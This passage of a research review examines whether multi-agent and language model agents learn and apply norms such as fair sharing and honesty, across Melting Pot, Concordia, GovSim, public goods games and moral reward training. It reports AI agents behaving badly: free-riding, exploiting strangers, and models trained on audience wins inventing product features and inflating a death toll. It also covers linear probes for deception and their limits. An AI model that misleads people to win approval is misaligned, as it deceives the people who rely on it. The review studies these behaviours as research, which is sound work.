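The copying test exposed a different weakness. In a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, one algorithm's agents did well together and with strangers, but badly when copies of a single agent filled every place. The agents had divided the work, and each relied on the others to do the rest. Similarly, an agent at the river could learn to always pick apples while its partner cleans, rather than learning to do its share of the cleaning. Its team would succeed, but seven copies of it would run out of apples because none of them would clean.

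Melting Pot does not test whether a norm learned in one game carries over to another. An agent's policy can't move between games because the observations and available actions may differ. For example, an agent that learned restraint in an orchard is never tested at a river.

### How a fixed program won

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest that the Melting Pot researchers and others ran in 2023. The contest used four games, including Clean Up and Allelopathic Harvest, the game about planting berries of one colour. Teams could practise on 22 scenarios, and the organisers held back 51 others for the final. The hidden scenarios varied the number and type of strangers, but came from the same range as the public ones. Before the final, teams received scores on 12 of the 51 and could adjust their agents in response, so those 12 weren't entirely new.

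Of the 23 teams in the final, 8 beat the best earlier result. The winning entry used hand-written rules and no learning.

In Clean Up, the winning team's agents first lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners, and the others on the wall picked apples for the rest of the game. One cleaner switched to picking apples if, in the last 20 steps, it had seen either no dirt or at least two other players in the water. The other followed the same rule but with a threshold of three players. Each returned to cleaning after three steps without an apple in view. These rules adapt to strangers surprisingly well. If the strangers clean, the two cleaners pick apples instead, and if the apples run out, they return to cleaning. The program contains no concept of a fair share, though a researcher who saw only the results might infer one.

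In the game Territory, players claim walls by painting them, and can eliminate each other. The same team's agents opened with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, so they could identify any neighbour that didn't perform it as a stranger. They later tried to shoot strangers while avoiding their fire. Other teams looked for ways to recognise their own side too. In one recording, two agents from the same entry eliminate the only stranger and then share the territory.

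Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores were often bad for the strangers they met, and that hand-written programs were the worst. They had chosen scenarios in which an agent could benefit both itself and the group, and hadn't anticipated programs that would treat teammates and strangers differently. The contest is therefore weak evidence about what learning agents can acquire, but better evidence about the test, because an entry can succeed with unfamiliar partners by using a few conditional rules.

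Two of the public scenarios in Allelopathic Harvest come close to the third test, the same setting under a different norm. In one, the agents visit a population that plants green berries, and in the other a population that plants red. The winning team submitted two versions of its berry program, one that always preferred red and one that always preferred green, so neither would change colour to suit its hosts. A slightly better program would plant whichever colour was already most common, which would work in both populations without understanding what the hosts approve of. To test for that understanding, the designers would have to separate the common colour from the approved one, for example with a field that is mostly red and a population that has begun to zap anyone who plants red.

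### Whether the winners were the best cooperators

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest to find out which abilities the entries had. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social demands it makes, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these labels and modelled an entry's expected score as a product:

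$$\Lambda = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\big[(1-\delta_j)\,\rho + \delta_j\,\theta_j\big]$$

Here δ*ⱼ* is 1 if the scenario makes demand *j* and 0 otherwise, θ*ⱼ* is the entry's ability to meet that demand, and ρ is a base rate that applies whenever a demand is absent. Higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, so they did especially well in scenarios with few social demands. Some lower-scoring entries were better than higher-scoring ones at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suspect that the higher-scoring entries gained much of their advantage where cooperating brought no extra reward.

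The finding about base rates seems sound, but the comparison of abilities is less so, because the model measures ability relative to an entry's own base rate. Suppose two entries both score 0.4 in a scenario whose only demand is to follow a convention. The first has a base rate of 0.95. Its other six factors multiply to 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, so its estimated ability is 0.4/0.74, or 0.54. The second has a base rate of 0.90. Its other factors multiply to about 0.53, so its estimated ability is 0.75. The generally weaker entry therefore gets a much higher estimate for following conventions, despite having the same score. This may explain some of the low scorers' apparent social skill. The researchers also caution that some demands occurred in only a few scenarios.

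### Language model agents in unfamiliar company

The next contest, in 2024, used language model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. In Concordia, a text-based simulation, agents write what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. Every entry ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the code around it, such as the agent's memory and the questions it asked itself.

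The five kinds of situation were friends choosing a pub together, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The 14 scenarios in the final kept these situations but changed the time and place, the number of players and the background characters. This is a somewhat harder test than Melting Pot's because both the partners and the story are new.

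The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (lowest possible) to 1 (highest possible). Averages varied a lot between scenarios and approached 0.9 in one. Only 5 of the 25 entries did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

An entry's success also depended on who else was playing. The researchers ranked entries by Elo rating, as in chess. After the first stage, the top entry had 1,588 points and the baseline had 1,477, a gap that in chess would give the top entry an expected score of about 65% against the baseline. The top five entries and the baseline then played among themselves. The entry that had been fourth won, and the first-stage leader came last, below the baseline.

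Smith and colleagues report that agents struggled when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. But the researchers labelled whole situations, and the labels overlap heavily. They list persuasion in every situation except haggling, and following conventions only in the reality show. The agents may therefore have struggled with the reality show for some reason other than its conventions.

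Agents can do well in the haggling game without being honest, so a high score would be weak evidence that honesty had carried over. In one case, much like the bruised apples example above, a merchant named Maeve Parsnipvale admits that her apples are a bit bruised, says they would make a delicious pie, and offers them for one and a half coins because she paid two. This looks like honest trading, but the game rewards the deal, so she would lose nothing by lying about what she paid unless the lie put the buyer off. Her admission about the bruises may also only confirm what the buyer can see.

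The low scores aren't good evidence that language models lack the concept of cooperation. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and it sometimes failed to produce a relevant answer. Smith and colleagues report that some agents lost track of their goals and some made selfish decisions, but a forgetful agent can look like a selfish one. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, and the researchers accept that the results may reflect overfitting to those scenarios rather than a limit on language models' ability to cooperate.

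### Carrying a value to actions never tried

An agent can apply a norm to a new case only if it recognises how the case resembles old ones. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested how much this ability depends on which cases an agent treats as alike.

Their agents chose among short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. The reward for each choice was close to the average rating people had given the action. An agent practised on 25 actions and then had to choose among 25 others without any further learning. The researchers gave each agent a fixed table of how similar each pair of actions was, taken from one of about twenty language models, so it couldn't learn its own way of representing them. They then compared each table with similarity ratings from people.

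A simple version of the calculation shows why the table matters. Suppose that an agent has tried two unrelated actions. "Steal candy" scored −2 and "return a lost wallet" scored +2. Its estimate for a new action is then

$$\hat{y} = c_1(-2) + c_2(+2)$$

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the new action's similarities to the two old ones. The new action is "keep a lost wallet". A person would consider it much like theft, say with similarities of 0.8 and 0.1, which gives an estimate of −1.4. An agent that goes by shared words would reverse the two numbers and arrive at +1.4. Both agents had the same rewards and learned them perfectly, but one of them keeps the wallet.

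The experiments supported this. Agents with more human-like tables earned more and chose fewer immoral actions, both in practice and among the unseen actions. Wynn and colleagues repeated the test with ratings for ten qualities, including honesty and fairness. The main exception was difficulty, for which a human-like table didn't significantly help with unseen actions. A human-like table also gave no advantage when the reward was based on the number of letters in a description, so it isn't better for everything. In separate simulations, agents with a sufficiently distorted table did worse than a standard method that used no table.

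This is the clearest evidence for the view that language supplies the concept. With the learning method and rewards held constant, whether agents carried a value over to new cases depended on similarities that came from human text. But the experiment gave the agents their representations, so the results don't show whether reward could have produced similar ones. The rewards were also human judgements of the quality being learned, which few environments provide. And because all 50 actions were short English descriptions based on a single set of examples about justice, the new cases weren't very different from the old ones.

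### Reading deception from a network's activity

Researchers can also look for a concept in a network that has already learned. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as its input. At any moment, a layer of a language model holds a list of thousands of numbers, *h*. A linear probe gives each number a weight and turns the total into a probability:

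$$P(\text{deceptive}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Researchers find the weights *w* and the constant *b* by running the model on many statements they have labelled honest or deceptive. If the probe then classifies new statements correctly, the activity contains information that separates honest statements from deceptive ones.

That information may not be about deception. In many tests, the prompt gives the model a reason to lie. A probe could get most answers right by detecting this pressure, but it would then raise a false alarm when a model told the truth under pressure. It could also detect falsehood, and so flag honest mistakes as lies. If a test counts false statements made in role-play as lies, as *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* does, a probe could pass it by detecting that the model was saying something it wouldn't normally say, which also happens when a model writes fiction.

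Even a probe that detects deception shows only that the network represents it, not that the network uses this information to choose its actions. A probe would easily have found disapproval in the classifiers of Vinitsky and colleagues' comparison agents, but deleting it would not have changed what those agents did. The problem is worse in language models, which have to represent deception just to continue a detective story, so finding that representation doesn't show that it affects whether the model itself lies.

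An intervention can show this. If *u* is the direction that the probe found, scaled to length 1, researchers can remove it from the activity while the model is writing:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u$$

Suppose researchers remove the signal from the model's activity and leave the rest unchanged. If the model then stopped warning buyers about bruises but still described fruit accurately when nobody stood to gain from a lie, that would be good evidence that it was using the signal to be honest. If nothing changes, the model may not use the signal, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

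Researchers can also add a signal to the model's activity instead of removing one, which is called steering. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, from 2025, applies this idea to honesty. Strong enough steering may make a model honest by a route that it never takes on its own, so the method can be useful even if it explains little about how the model normally works. Removing a signal is the better test of whether the model relies on it. This test needs a control, in which researchers remove a random direction of similar strength, because any damage can change what a model does.

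### Narrow training or a missing concept

People who think reward is enough can reasonably reply that agents transfer poorly to strangers because they have met too few of them. The agents in the 2021 Melting Pot experiments trained in one game with a handful of partners, and nothing in their rewards distinguished a general norm from a routine that worked only in that setting. Consistent with this, one contest team's agents behaved badly in two games when they trained only with each other, and improved after the team added other characters to the training.

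This reply claims both that reward in a varied enough world produces behaviour that carries over, and that the agent needs no representation of the norm to behave this way. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, because variety might force a representation to form. An agent that has to be honest in only one market can memorise what a bruise looks like. In a thousand markets with different goods, a single signal for "this buyer is being misled" may be much easier to learn than a thousand separate habits. Reward would then be enough to teach the norm, but the agent would still be representing it.

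Testing agents in more games won't distinguish between these claims unless researchers also look inside the networks. An experiment that did both could use simulated markets that reward sellers, as suggested earlier, when buyers correctly guess the condition of the goods. Some sellers would train from scratch in one market and others from scratch in hundreds, for the same total number of steps. A third group would start from a language model and train in the same hundreds of markets. All three groups would use the same signals and controls throughout and would learn to turn goods around for harmless reasons, such as fitting them into a basket.

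The test would then give sellers a way to mislead buyers that was never rewarded or penalized in training. If the sellers trained only on false statements and silence, they might now be able to turn the bruised side of the fruit away from the buyer. The sellers would no longer be learning, and nobody would inspect the goods. The researchers would also train a probe on the familiar markets, using examples that include honest mistakes and truthful answers under pressure. They would then remove the direction the probe found while the sellers traded in the new market.

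If sellers trained in hundreds of markets showed the bruise and those trained in one market hid it, narrow training would explain the failures. If removing the signal then made the successful sellers hide bruises but left their other trading skills intact, reward would have built a representation of the norm without language. If no removal had more effect than the random control, that would be the best evidence yet that agents can follow a norm without representing it, although the signal might also be spread too widely for a single removal to eliminate. If sellers trained from scratch kept hiding the bruise however many markets they had seen, while those that started from a language model showed it, that would be strong evidence that agents need language to learn a norm that carries over to new situations.

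## Whether agents that know a norm in words act on it

An agent built on a language model knows words such as "honest" and "fair share" from the start and can usually explain them well, but it may not act on them when it has to make a choice. Researchers have tested this by giving language models a resource to share or a product to sell. They have also trained models further on rewards that either favour a norm or conflict with it.

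### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), in which five agents running on the same language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch. The program then reveals everyone's catch, the agents discuss it in ordinary language, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. A run succeeds if the stock doesn't fall below 5 tons for 12 months. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

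The most that the group can take without shrinking the stock is

$$f(t) = \max\{x \mid g(h(t) - x) \ge h(t)\}$$

where *h* is the current stock and *g* is the rule for regrowth. For a full lake this is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. The instructions explained the rules without urging the agents to be either greedy or cooperative.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, running each one five times in each version. The table shows some of the results.

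| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival in months | Average total catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen 110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 |

The best model succeeded in only 8 of its 15 runs. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is weak evidence about current systems.

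Greed is a weaker explanation for this than it might seem, because a selfish agent that could plan ahead would have taken only its fair share for most of the year. The Llama 3 agents emptied every resource in the first month and got 20 tons each, when a year of restraint would have brought each of them 120. If four agents had taken 10 tons each in the first month and the fifth had taken the remaining 60, the fifth would have ended the year with half of what it could have had. Taking all 60 tons beats restraint only from the eighth month, when the five remaining monthly shares total 50 tons.

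The researchers think this happened because most models couldn't work out the long-term effects of how much they took. When asked to choose a catch without any group discussion, no model picked a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. The models' scores on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in how long their groups survived. An agent that can't calculate the effects of its catch looks like one that doesn't care about them, much as a forgetful agent could look selfish in the Concordia contest.

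### "What if everybody does that?"

Piatti and colleagues then tried a remedy from moral philosophy called universalization, which means judging an act by what would happen if everyone did it. They told each agent, in a sentence added to its memory, that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups survived four months longer on average, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 units.

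The sentence that improved the agents' conduct contained both a moral principle and the sustainable threshold, already calculated, so agents that could not work out the safe catch no longer had to. Either could explain the improvement. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving one group only the number and asking another group only "What if everybody does that?" If only the number helped, the agents' problem had been calculating the threshold, and the moral question had no effect.

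Conversation also helped agents limit their use of the resource. Among the four models that succeeded in more than a tenth of their runs, overuse was 22% higher without it. Agents that could talk mostly negotiated catch limits or shared information. Only 1% of what they said fell into a category that included punishing others and making excuses, so these groups kept their limits with very little open disapproval.

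The limits were also fragile when a newcomer joined. In another test, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined, which was told to maximise its own profit and didn't know what the others had agreed. The success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch fell by almost half. In one successful run, the newcomer caught a lot in its first month and then cut back after the others talked to it, but one run doesn't show that groups can usually persuade newcomers to cut back. The public goods game of Cross and colleagues had no newcomer of this kind.

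Researchers still use GovSim as a test bed. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a GovSim commons to study self-government, and cites other 2026 work on elected leaders and on reputation as a remedy for collapse.

### Voting on a norm without knowing the payoffs

GovSim's prompts include exactly how the fish regrow, but people who share a real lake usually don't know this. A model's training data may also include such games, so it could be recalling the accepted answer. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, therefore withheld the rules that determine payoffs. Their agents choose how much effort to put into fishing, see what they and a few others got, and have to work out the consequences.

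The stock regrows by the logistic law, a standard formula in fisheries research:

$$R_{t+1} = R^{+} + r\,R^{+}\left(1 - \frac{R^{+}}{K}\right)$$

Here *R*⁺ is what remains after fishing, *K* is the lake's capacity and *r* is the growth rate. Growth peaks at *rK*/4, when the lake is half full. In the harsh version of the game, *r* is 0.2, so the lake yields at most 5% of its capacity per round. In the rich version, *r* is 0.6 and the lake yields at most 15%. A full GovSim lake yields 50%. Each agent also eats a fixed amount every round, and the run ends when the stock collapses or the first agent starves, so agents can also fail by fishing too little.

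After fishing, agents can pay to punish another agent. Each agent then writes a one-sentence norm, and the group votes. The program shows the winning norm to every agent before the next round. Researchers start each agent with either an altruistic belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or a selfish one about catching as much as possible while fish are plentiful.

In the harsh lake, groups running on three larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer when they started with altruistic beliefs. Groups running on smaller models collapsed early regardless of their starting beliefs. In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit and did significantly better than groups running on any other model, especially when they started with selfish beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups usually ended near round 30. They had settled on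 cautious norms and fished less than the lake could sustain.

Those two models may have followed their norm faithfully. If a group agrees to spare the lake and then goes hungry, it chose a bad norm, but the run is not evidence that it disobeyed. Survival time depends on both the quality of the norm and the agents' compliance with it. Comparing each agent's effort with the norm its group had just adopted would measure compliance alone.

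Gupta and colleagues tested whether the sentence chosen by vote mattered. In groups running on three of the models, they removed the vote, the information about how well others were doing, or both.

| What the agents had | Average survival in rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Only information about others' success | 17.6 |
| Only the vote | 27.1 |
| Both | About 23.0 |

The last figure is calculated from the other three averages and the paper's overall average of 21.0 rounds, which appears to cover all four versions equally. If it is right, voting alone worked better than voting combined with news of who was doing well. Seeing a neighbour get rich by overfishing may tempt an agent to break the rule it has just voted for.

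The benefit of voting depended heavily on the model. With only the vote, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, hardly longer than the average group with neither source of help, while the other two models averaged 32.3. The agents chose the norm themselves and were reminded of it in plain words every round, which improved the outcome for some models but apparently did nothing for GPT-4o.

### When calculation favours free-riding

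DeepSeek-R1, which succeeded with the lake, is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. In a different game, however, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that more reasoning tended to go with less cooperation.

Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round an agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common fund, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally among its members. An agent's payoff from the fund is

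$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{1.6\sum_j c_j}{N}$$

where *e* is the 20 tokens, *c* is a contribution and *N* is the number of members. With all seven in one fund, each token contributed returns only 0.23 to the agent that gave it. Before contributing, agents choose between a fund with sanctions and one without. Members of the first get another 20 tokens, which they can keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. One token buys a reward of 1 or a fine of 3. If everyone in that fund contributes everything and keeps the extra tokens, each ends the round with 52. If nobody contributes, each ends it with 40.

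The researchers counted agents that gave 5 tokens or fewer as free riders and those that gave at least 15 as high contributors.

| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | High contributors | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 92% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 77% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 53% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 24% | 0.60 |
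| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 44% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 11% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 66% | 0.88 |

The last five rows are reasoning models from OpenAI. Each contributed less on average than every conventional model, and for two of them, most agents were free riders. People in the experiment that inspired the game gave 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded. The conventional models contributed well but hardly punished anyone, so fines can't explain why they kept cooperating.

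The three rows for o3-mini don't fit the paper's title very well. They compare the same model at different levels of reasoning effort, which isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing o1-mini with Llama, since those two differ in many other ways. Average contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 to 12.6, but the agents also became more divided. At high effort, two thirds were high contributors and nearly a third were free riders, and the agents' average payoff of 37 tokens was lower than it would have been if nobody had contributed or punished.

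An agent that thinks ahead in the lake game finds that restraint benefits it, but in the public goods game it finds that it loses about three quarters of a token for each one it gives away. It also can't build a reputation there, because the game shuffles the agents' identifiers every round and doesn't let them talk. Hughes and colleagues' human groups also failed to keep a river clean when they were anonymous. Reasoning may help a model work out what benefits it, and so support a norm only when following the norm benefits the model too.

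The prompts also deliberately left out any goal or expectation, so no one had told these agents to cooperate. In terms of the theory of appropriateness, a model could reasonably treat the situation as an economics exercise and play accordingly. The results show that some models don't apply a norm of contributing when the game is unlabelled, but not that they would break such a norm if the group had stated it. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

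### Building the norm into the reward

Designers can reward the conduct they want from a model instead of relying on whatever norm it already has. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this first with simple agents that have no language. The agents play a two-player game 10,000 times, see only both players' last moves, and learn by Q-learning. A selfish agent's reward is its own payoff, while the other agents receive rewards based on moral theories.

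In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. The table shows the values of four of the rewards for each combination of moves.

| Agent | Reward | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
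| Utilitarian | The two payoffs added | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality | 1 minus the gap between the payoffs, divided by their sum | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A fifth agent, which the researchers call deontological after duty-based ethics, pays a penalty for defecting on a partner who cooperated in the previous round:

$$R_M^t = \begin{cases} -5 & \text{if } a_M^t = D \text{ and } a_O^{t-1} = C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

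Here *a*<sub>M</sub> is the agent's move, *a*<sub>O</sub> is its partner's, and *C* and *D* stand for cooperating and defecting.

The utilitarian, kindness and deontological agents all learned to cooperate with each other every time. This is unsurprising for the first two. The utilitarian reward is one point higher for cooperating than for defecting, whatever the partner does, so that agent no longer faces a dilemma. The equality agent did worse, ending in mutual defection in half its runs against a copy of itself and in all its runs against a selfish agent. Its reward is as high when both players defect as when both cooperate, because both outcomes leave the players equal. Tennant and colleagues report that it did slowly learn to cooperate with much longer training.

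The selfish agent exploited all three cooperators in every run. For the utilitarian agent that is the correct outcome, since being exploited still adds a point to the total. It is odd for the deontological agent, whose norm only forbids defecting on someone who has cooperated. After a partner defects, its reward is zero whichever move it makes. All its estimates also start at zero, so under the published update rule the two moves stay exactly tied. It therefore presumably keeps cooperating with a partner that keeps defecting because of how the program breaks ties. An observer who saw only the behaviour would credit the agent with unconditional kindness, even though it was never rewarded for that.

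*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tests language models on dilemmas in which the ethical choice conflicts with their incentives. It cites earlier findings that moral constraints can encourage cooperation but also make a model easier to exploit.

### Moral rewards for a language model

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied these rewards to an agent that already has moral vocabulary. They used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2, a small language model with 2 billion parameters, on repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. One reward was utilitarian, the sum of both players' payoffs. Another was deontological and penalized the model for defecting against an opponent who had just cooperated. The researchers prefer such formulas to the usual practice of collecting people's judgements of a model's answers, because anyone can read a formula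 and see which value it encodes.

The training worked in the game itself. A model that had first learned a selfish strategy from the game's own payoffs unlearned it after the reward changed to a moral one. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to four games the model had not trained on.

This is better evidence of transfer than the Melting Pot tests provide, since the trained policy was moved to a different game. But the new games are small tables of payoffs like the old one, and are very different from a fishing village or a market stall. The transfer is also harder to interpret because the model's behaviour changed when Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two action words used in training. If the model had learned to choose actions by their effect on the other player, it should have cooperated just as often after the swap, using the other word. It seems to have learned,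 at least in part, to prefer a particular word.

Other researchers have tried to train the same kind of disposition in different ways. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) computes what a self-interested player and a morally motivated one would each do in a Prisoner's Dilemma where players move in turn, and trains GPT-4o to imitate one or the other. *MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model a chosen moral framework through written scenarios, then tests it on new ones. The test prompt contains only "You are a helpful assistant", a useful precaution because a prompt that names the framework could produce the right answers without the training.

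### Selling to an audience that cannot check

Most companies that train a model further will want it to do a job well, and the reward may not account for morality. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when the job is to win an audience. They had two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful and keep to the source.

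For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated customers, voters or readers, all run by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, gave their thoughts on both and picked one. The researchers kept the message that most of them preferred and trained the model to produce more like it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)\right]$$

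Here *m*<sub>y</sub> is the winning message together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and *a* is the description the model started from. This method is similar to reinforcement learning but simpler, with a win counting as the reward and training discarding the losing messages. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think.

Both methods made the models slightly more persuasive. Trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. To check the gain, El and Zou showed people 925 pairs of product descriptions, and they preferred the trained Llama's description 56.2% of the time.

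GPT-4o then compared each message with its source and flagged problems. The table gives the share of messages that it flagged as misleading.

| | Untrained | Trained on winning messages | Trained with text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales pitches, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Campaign statements, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Campaign statements, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
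| Social media posts, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media posts, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

In one example, the untrained model didn't mention what a watch case was made of. After training on winning pitches, it praised the "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described soft silicone, which isn't in the product description. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts increased in both models.

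The abstract gives these results as relative increases, which makes them sound bigger. The 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two different versions of Llama, and the version with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9% in sales. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

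Some of the changes are also too small to be strong evidence. El and Zou evaluated the models on 1,024 products, so Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60% is about three extra pitches. They ran the GPT-4o check three times and got similar results, which shows that the judge is consistent but not that another 1,024 products would give the same result. The number of Qwen's social media posts that were flagged rose much more, from about 17 to about 49. The overall direction is also fairly consistent, with increases in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception is Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate as they became more popular.

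The simulated customers saw the pitches but not the product description, so the chance of detection in the earlier inequality for false reports was zero, and an invented feature could only help. Unlike MASK, the GPT-4o check does not measure what the model believes, so it cannot distinguish a model that has learned to lie from one that has become careless about details.

### Never connected, or outweighed

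A model that can explain honesty might still invent a silicone case in a sales pitch for either of two reasons. It may be able to discuss deception because it has read about it, while whether a buyer will be misled has no effect on how it writes a pitch. Or perhaps the concept of honesty did influence its pitches, but the reward for winning outweighed it.

A small model of the choice shows why the pitches alone can't settle this. Suppose that a model picks between a true pitch and a false one, with odds given by

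$$\log\frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})} = \beta g - \kappa$$

where *g* is the extra sales that the false pitch would bring, β is how strongly the model's choices follow sales, and κ is how strongly they are tied to honesty. On the first reading, κ is zero. On the second, κ is positive but smaller than β*g*. The numbers below are made up.

| | Chance of the false pitch when it sells better | Chance when both sell equally well |
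|---|---|---|
| Never tied (β*g* = 1, κ = 0) | 73% | 50% |
| Tied but outweighed (β*g* = 3, κ = 2) | 73% | 12% |

The two models behave identically when lying gives them an advantage. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to test cases where it doesn't, for example by having them choose between two pitches that earlier customers liked equally well, only one of which is true.

Before any competition began, El and Zou's untrained models misrepresented the product in less than 3% of their pitches. This might reflect honesty or a habit of sticking to the text in front of them. An experimenter could distinguish the two by changing only whether anyone will rely on the pitch. A model that avoids misleading people should invent features freely for an advertisement in a comic novel, where no one will buy the product, but not when the same advertisement is for a real shop. A model that only sticks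 to the text would behave the same way in both cases.

There is more direct evidence that an agent's choices can differ from the norms it knows in words. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites findings that language models typically give inconsistent verdicts on moral dilemmas when researchers repeat the question, and that superficial changes of wording make the verdicts even less consistent. The paper aims to measure whether the newest agents have a coherent policy at all. If a verdict depends on phrasing, it is hard to say that any norm determines it. The results of swapping words in Gemma's Prisoner's Dilemma support the same conclusion.

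The lake and the public goods game are weaker evidence on this question than they seem. Most of the GovSim groups ruined themselves along with each other, which suggests that they misjudged the consequences and that a closer link between knowing a norm and acting on it would not have saved them. In the public goods game, the free riders had good reasons to keep their tokens and no stated norm to follow. The researchers could test whether those models weigh norms at all by adding a sentence that says members of this group give at least 15 tokens, and then varying how much each token returns to the giver. If the sentence raises contributions when the giver loses few tokens but stops working as the loss grows, the model is trading the norm off against its payoff. If the sentence changes nothing even when the giver loses almost no tokens, the norm does not affect the model's choices.

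For a model trained to win, "outweighed" is ambiguous. The free riders could calculate the cost of contributing as they decided, but El and Zou's models never saw a sales figure when they wrote a pitch. The reward had changed the network earlier, during training, and could have done so by adding a strong tendency to make exciting claims or by weakening whatever had kept the model truthful. An experimenter could test this by telling a trained model that the customer has already paid and just wants a description of what is in the box. If the model stops inventing the silicone, the restraint is still there and the aim of selling had overridden it. If the model still invents it, training has either eroded the restraint or built a habit that bypasses it.

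The experimenter should also ask the trained model, in a separate question, whether the product description mentions silicone. This resembles OpenAI's confessions, except that no reward depends on the answer. A correct reply would show that the model can still tell what the description says and that training changed only its behavior. A wrong reply would suggest that it no longer can, which is a failure of accuracy rather than honesty.

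Both readings also assume that competition caused the change, which the comparison with an untrained model can't quite establish. Training a model on its own writing may make it drift from its sources whichever pieces the researchers choose. Qwen's sales pitches give some reason to suspect this. Training on winning pitches raised its rate of misrepresentation by more than half, but its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Training a model on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the drift happens anyway. If that model invented features just as often, then the reward for winning didn't cause the increase in misrepresentation, at least in sales.
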